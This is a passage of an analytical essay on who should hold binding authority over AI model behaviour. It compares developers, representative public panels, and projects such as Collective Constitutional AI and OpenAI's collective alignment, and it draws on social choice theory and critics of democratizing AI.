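The best reply is to have the representative group deliberate about a rule instead of rating outputs. The rule might allow partisan letters for private individuals but not for campaigns, and ordinary raters or a model could then apply it to thousands of outputs. The group would have authority, and the raters would extend its judgement instead of the developer's. Paying 300 people for two eight-hour days at $28 an hour, the lowest rate Meta paid for Community Alignment, would cost about $134,000, which is affordable. But accepting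 this reply means largely giving up the idea that ratings themselves carry authority. At most, the group might rate a few hard cases to show how it understands its own rule.

The organisers also have to decide which public the group represents. The letter concerns one town, but the model may serve users in a hundred countries, and a panel of Americans has no obvious standing to decide what the model does in Kenya. Separate national panels would help with national questions, but someone would still have to define each panel's public before it met. Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar "bootstrapping problem", in which every democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that it can't justify to someone who rejects them. Parliaments face this problem too, and people still regard some as more legitimate than others. So the problem counts against claims of perfect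 legitimacy, but a panel can still be more legitimate than a company's staff.

### Whether a developer can bind itself

Raters work for the developer, so it is hard to see how they could have authority over it. Coyne's comparison with an independent government agency is fair, but those agencies usually have protections such as fixed terms. A rater pool would need guaranteed pay, and the developer would have to give up the power to remove people for their answers. Ovadya and colleagues note that outside organisations often run such processes, much as vendors supply election systems. An outside organisation may still want the developer's next contract, so the developer should commit to several rounds in advance.

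Control of the agenda is harder to give away. A developer that never touches a vote can still choose the prompts, the outputs people see, the rule for combining votes, and whether to ask at all. Ovadya and colleagues rank arrangements by how much of this power has moved:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the developer decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the developer, who interprets the result |
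| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically, for instance before each major release |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such decisions happen |

The third premise requires at least level 3. At level 3, a developer that expects to lose on political persuasion can still avoid raising the subject. Level 4 would prevent this.

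A promise to use the group's labels also guarantees little as long as the developer decides how much they count in training. A better promise would be a result that outsiders can test, for example that the finished model will write the letter for at least 95% of similar requests.

A group's decisions can be binding within limits. The developer could rule out illegal or technically impossible outcomes beforehand, or exclude some subjects from the group's control. But the decisions wouldn't be binding if the developer could later ignore those it thinks are mistaken, because the group's authority only makes a difference when the developer disagrees.

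### What developers and researchers have tried

Coyne counts jury learning, Gordon and colleagues' method of predicting raters' labels, as an example of authority, but the practitioner chooses who sits on the jury. Suppose a joke offends 90% of a minority and 5% of everyone else. If the minority holds six of the 12 seats on a jury, an average of 47.5% of jurors will find the joke offensive. With seven seats, the average rises to about 55%. Under majority rule, then, whoever allocates the seats largely determines the verdict. Gordon and colleagues defend the method partly because no classifier can satisfy every user and jury learning makes the choice of jurors explicit.

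The jurors also never cast these votes. A prediction may be excellent evidence of how someone would vote, but that person hasn't decided anything and can't object or change her mind. Any reward model has this problem when it scores outputs that no rater has seen.

Collective Constitutional AI let people choose rules instead of rating outputs. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the two organisations sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own through Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation. This gave them some control over the agenda, which people who rank ready-made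 outputs lack.

The developer's staff still took part in the later steps. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huang and Siddarth, of the Collective Intelligence Project, ran the collection of public input. They and two Anthropic researchers then turned it into principles for training, and Anthropic led the training and evaluation. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with Anthropic's constitution in some areas and had different preferences in others. The public's principles were used to train a research model, and Ovadya and colleagues add that one clause was later used to train a deployed model. They place the project at level 1 because Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how it would accept or reject the public's proposals.

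OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project closer to ordinary rating. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. All could read English. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI selected the prompts, generated three of the responses to cover different realistic opinions, and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

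OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a model apply the Spec to rank the same responses. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The company concludes that the public largely agrees with the Spec. But it also says that the ranking model's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which could have produced some of the agreement. Having the model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much the document contributed.

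Where participants disagreed with the Spec, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It warned that changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged responses in isolation, for example considering erotica without weighing children's safety. It says the study wasn't designed to capture social risks such as targeted political persuasion. That is a good reason not to treat the rankings as a decision, though the omission resulted from OpenAI's own study design.

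| Attempt | Who set the agenda | Who took part | What changed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | The practitioner, who also picks the jury | People already in a dataset, through predicted votes | A classifier's verdicts | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The organisers, though participants could add rules | About 1,000 US adults | A research model, and one clause for a deployed model | No |
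| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | Parts of the Model Spec | No |

Meta has tried binding authority and representativeness separately. By Ovadya and colleagues' account, its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, but Meta didn't design the board to be democratically representative. Its Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company. None of these projects gives a representative group the final decision. In its later *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in mechanisms like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. But because OpenAI can decline the resulting advice, collective alignment doesn't give people that control.

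### The rule for combining votes

A group with binding power still needs a rule for turning its members' views into a decision. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should draw on it when people's feedback conflicts.

With only two options, the theory favours majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one changed vote break a tie. That supports going with the 600 people who preferred the letter. But majority rule has a weaker claim on people who always lose. Coyne notes that it seems fairest when people vote on many issues and have other chances to be in the majority. If the same 400 people vote together on 50 questions about political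 speech, they may lose all 50.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only voters' rankings of those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Reward models fitted to pooled comparisons approximate the Borda count, which violates the second condition, so adding or removing a third output can change the winner. Someone must choose a rule before the public can decide, and a developer that chooses it after seeing the votes can sometimes pick one that produces the result it wants.

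The same problem arises when people vote on principles. Suppose a constitution has room for ten principles, and 60% of a group support one list of ten while 40% support a different ten. If the most popular principles win, the majority fills every place. A proportional rule would give the majority six places and the minority four, but the resulting constitution might contradict itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone.

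A developer could avoid outvoting anyone by adopting only what nearly everybody accepts. Steingrüber and Baum worry that this lowest common denominator would contain too little to regulate a model. OpenAI's project concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, but the gaps between participants and the Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. People disagree strongly about these subjects, so a consensus rule would often leave the developer to decide them.

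There may be no need for one answer. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) reviews ten OpenAI-funded projects on public participation and criticises their shared assumptions that participation concerns a single model and should produce principles everyone agrees on. For matters of personal taste, users could choose different settings. Different settings wouldn't resolve the dispute over the letter, because the neighbours would receive it whatever settings they had chosen.

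### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2023) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that the call for participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices behind the call. He also argues that participation duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in ways that create injustice, and that popular decisions have moral blind spots. He would instead improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions.

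His point about duplication is strong where a legislature has acted or can act. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper broadly sympathetic to participation, also holds that democratic institutions and law should settle some norms, especially where coercion is involved. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments are often slower than developers, that some are undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders. A legislature is also unlikely to write rules for most of a chatbot's default behaviour. A panel has little to add if a parliament has already decided, for example, when software may produce campaign material, but otherwise either the panel or the company will in practice decide.

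The objection about resources is less convincing when a paid panel considers only a few important questions, though it would be serious if every decision needed a panel. Moral blind spots are a real danger, but a company's staff have them too and are usually a less varied group. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. Even if it is right, that doesn't show that a particular panel deserves to be obeyed.

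Coyne argues for leaving some decisions with the developer partly because it has an interest in its own product, including its reputation and perhaps its free speech. This argument is persuasive for tone, but weaker for political persuasion, where much of the harm falls on other people, and weaker still if users have no alternative. He also warns that sharing decisions may leave nobody responsible for harm, but the law could hold a company liable for a product whose rules a panel wrote, just as it can for a part that a supplier made. A company that accepted this liability might insist on a veto over dangerous decisions, which would put the arrangement at level 2.

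LaCroix would ask for whom the resulting model is aligned, and what is lost in aligning it. He separates three sources of misalignment: an objective that is a poor proxy for what people want, information that one side lacks, and disagreement over whose interests count. A fair procedure mainly addresses the third. For example, a perfectly representative panel might want the letter to be honest, but the reward model trained on its choices might learn only to favour confident prose. Residents who suspected this couldn't check by inspecting the model.

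LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. This is too pessimistic when the objective is a specific promise, such as writing the letter when asked, because outsiders can count how often a model does so. The claim is more plausible when the objective is to leave the town better governed, which is presumably what the panel and the staff were arguing about.
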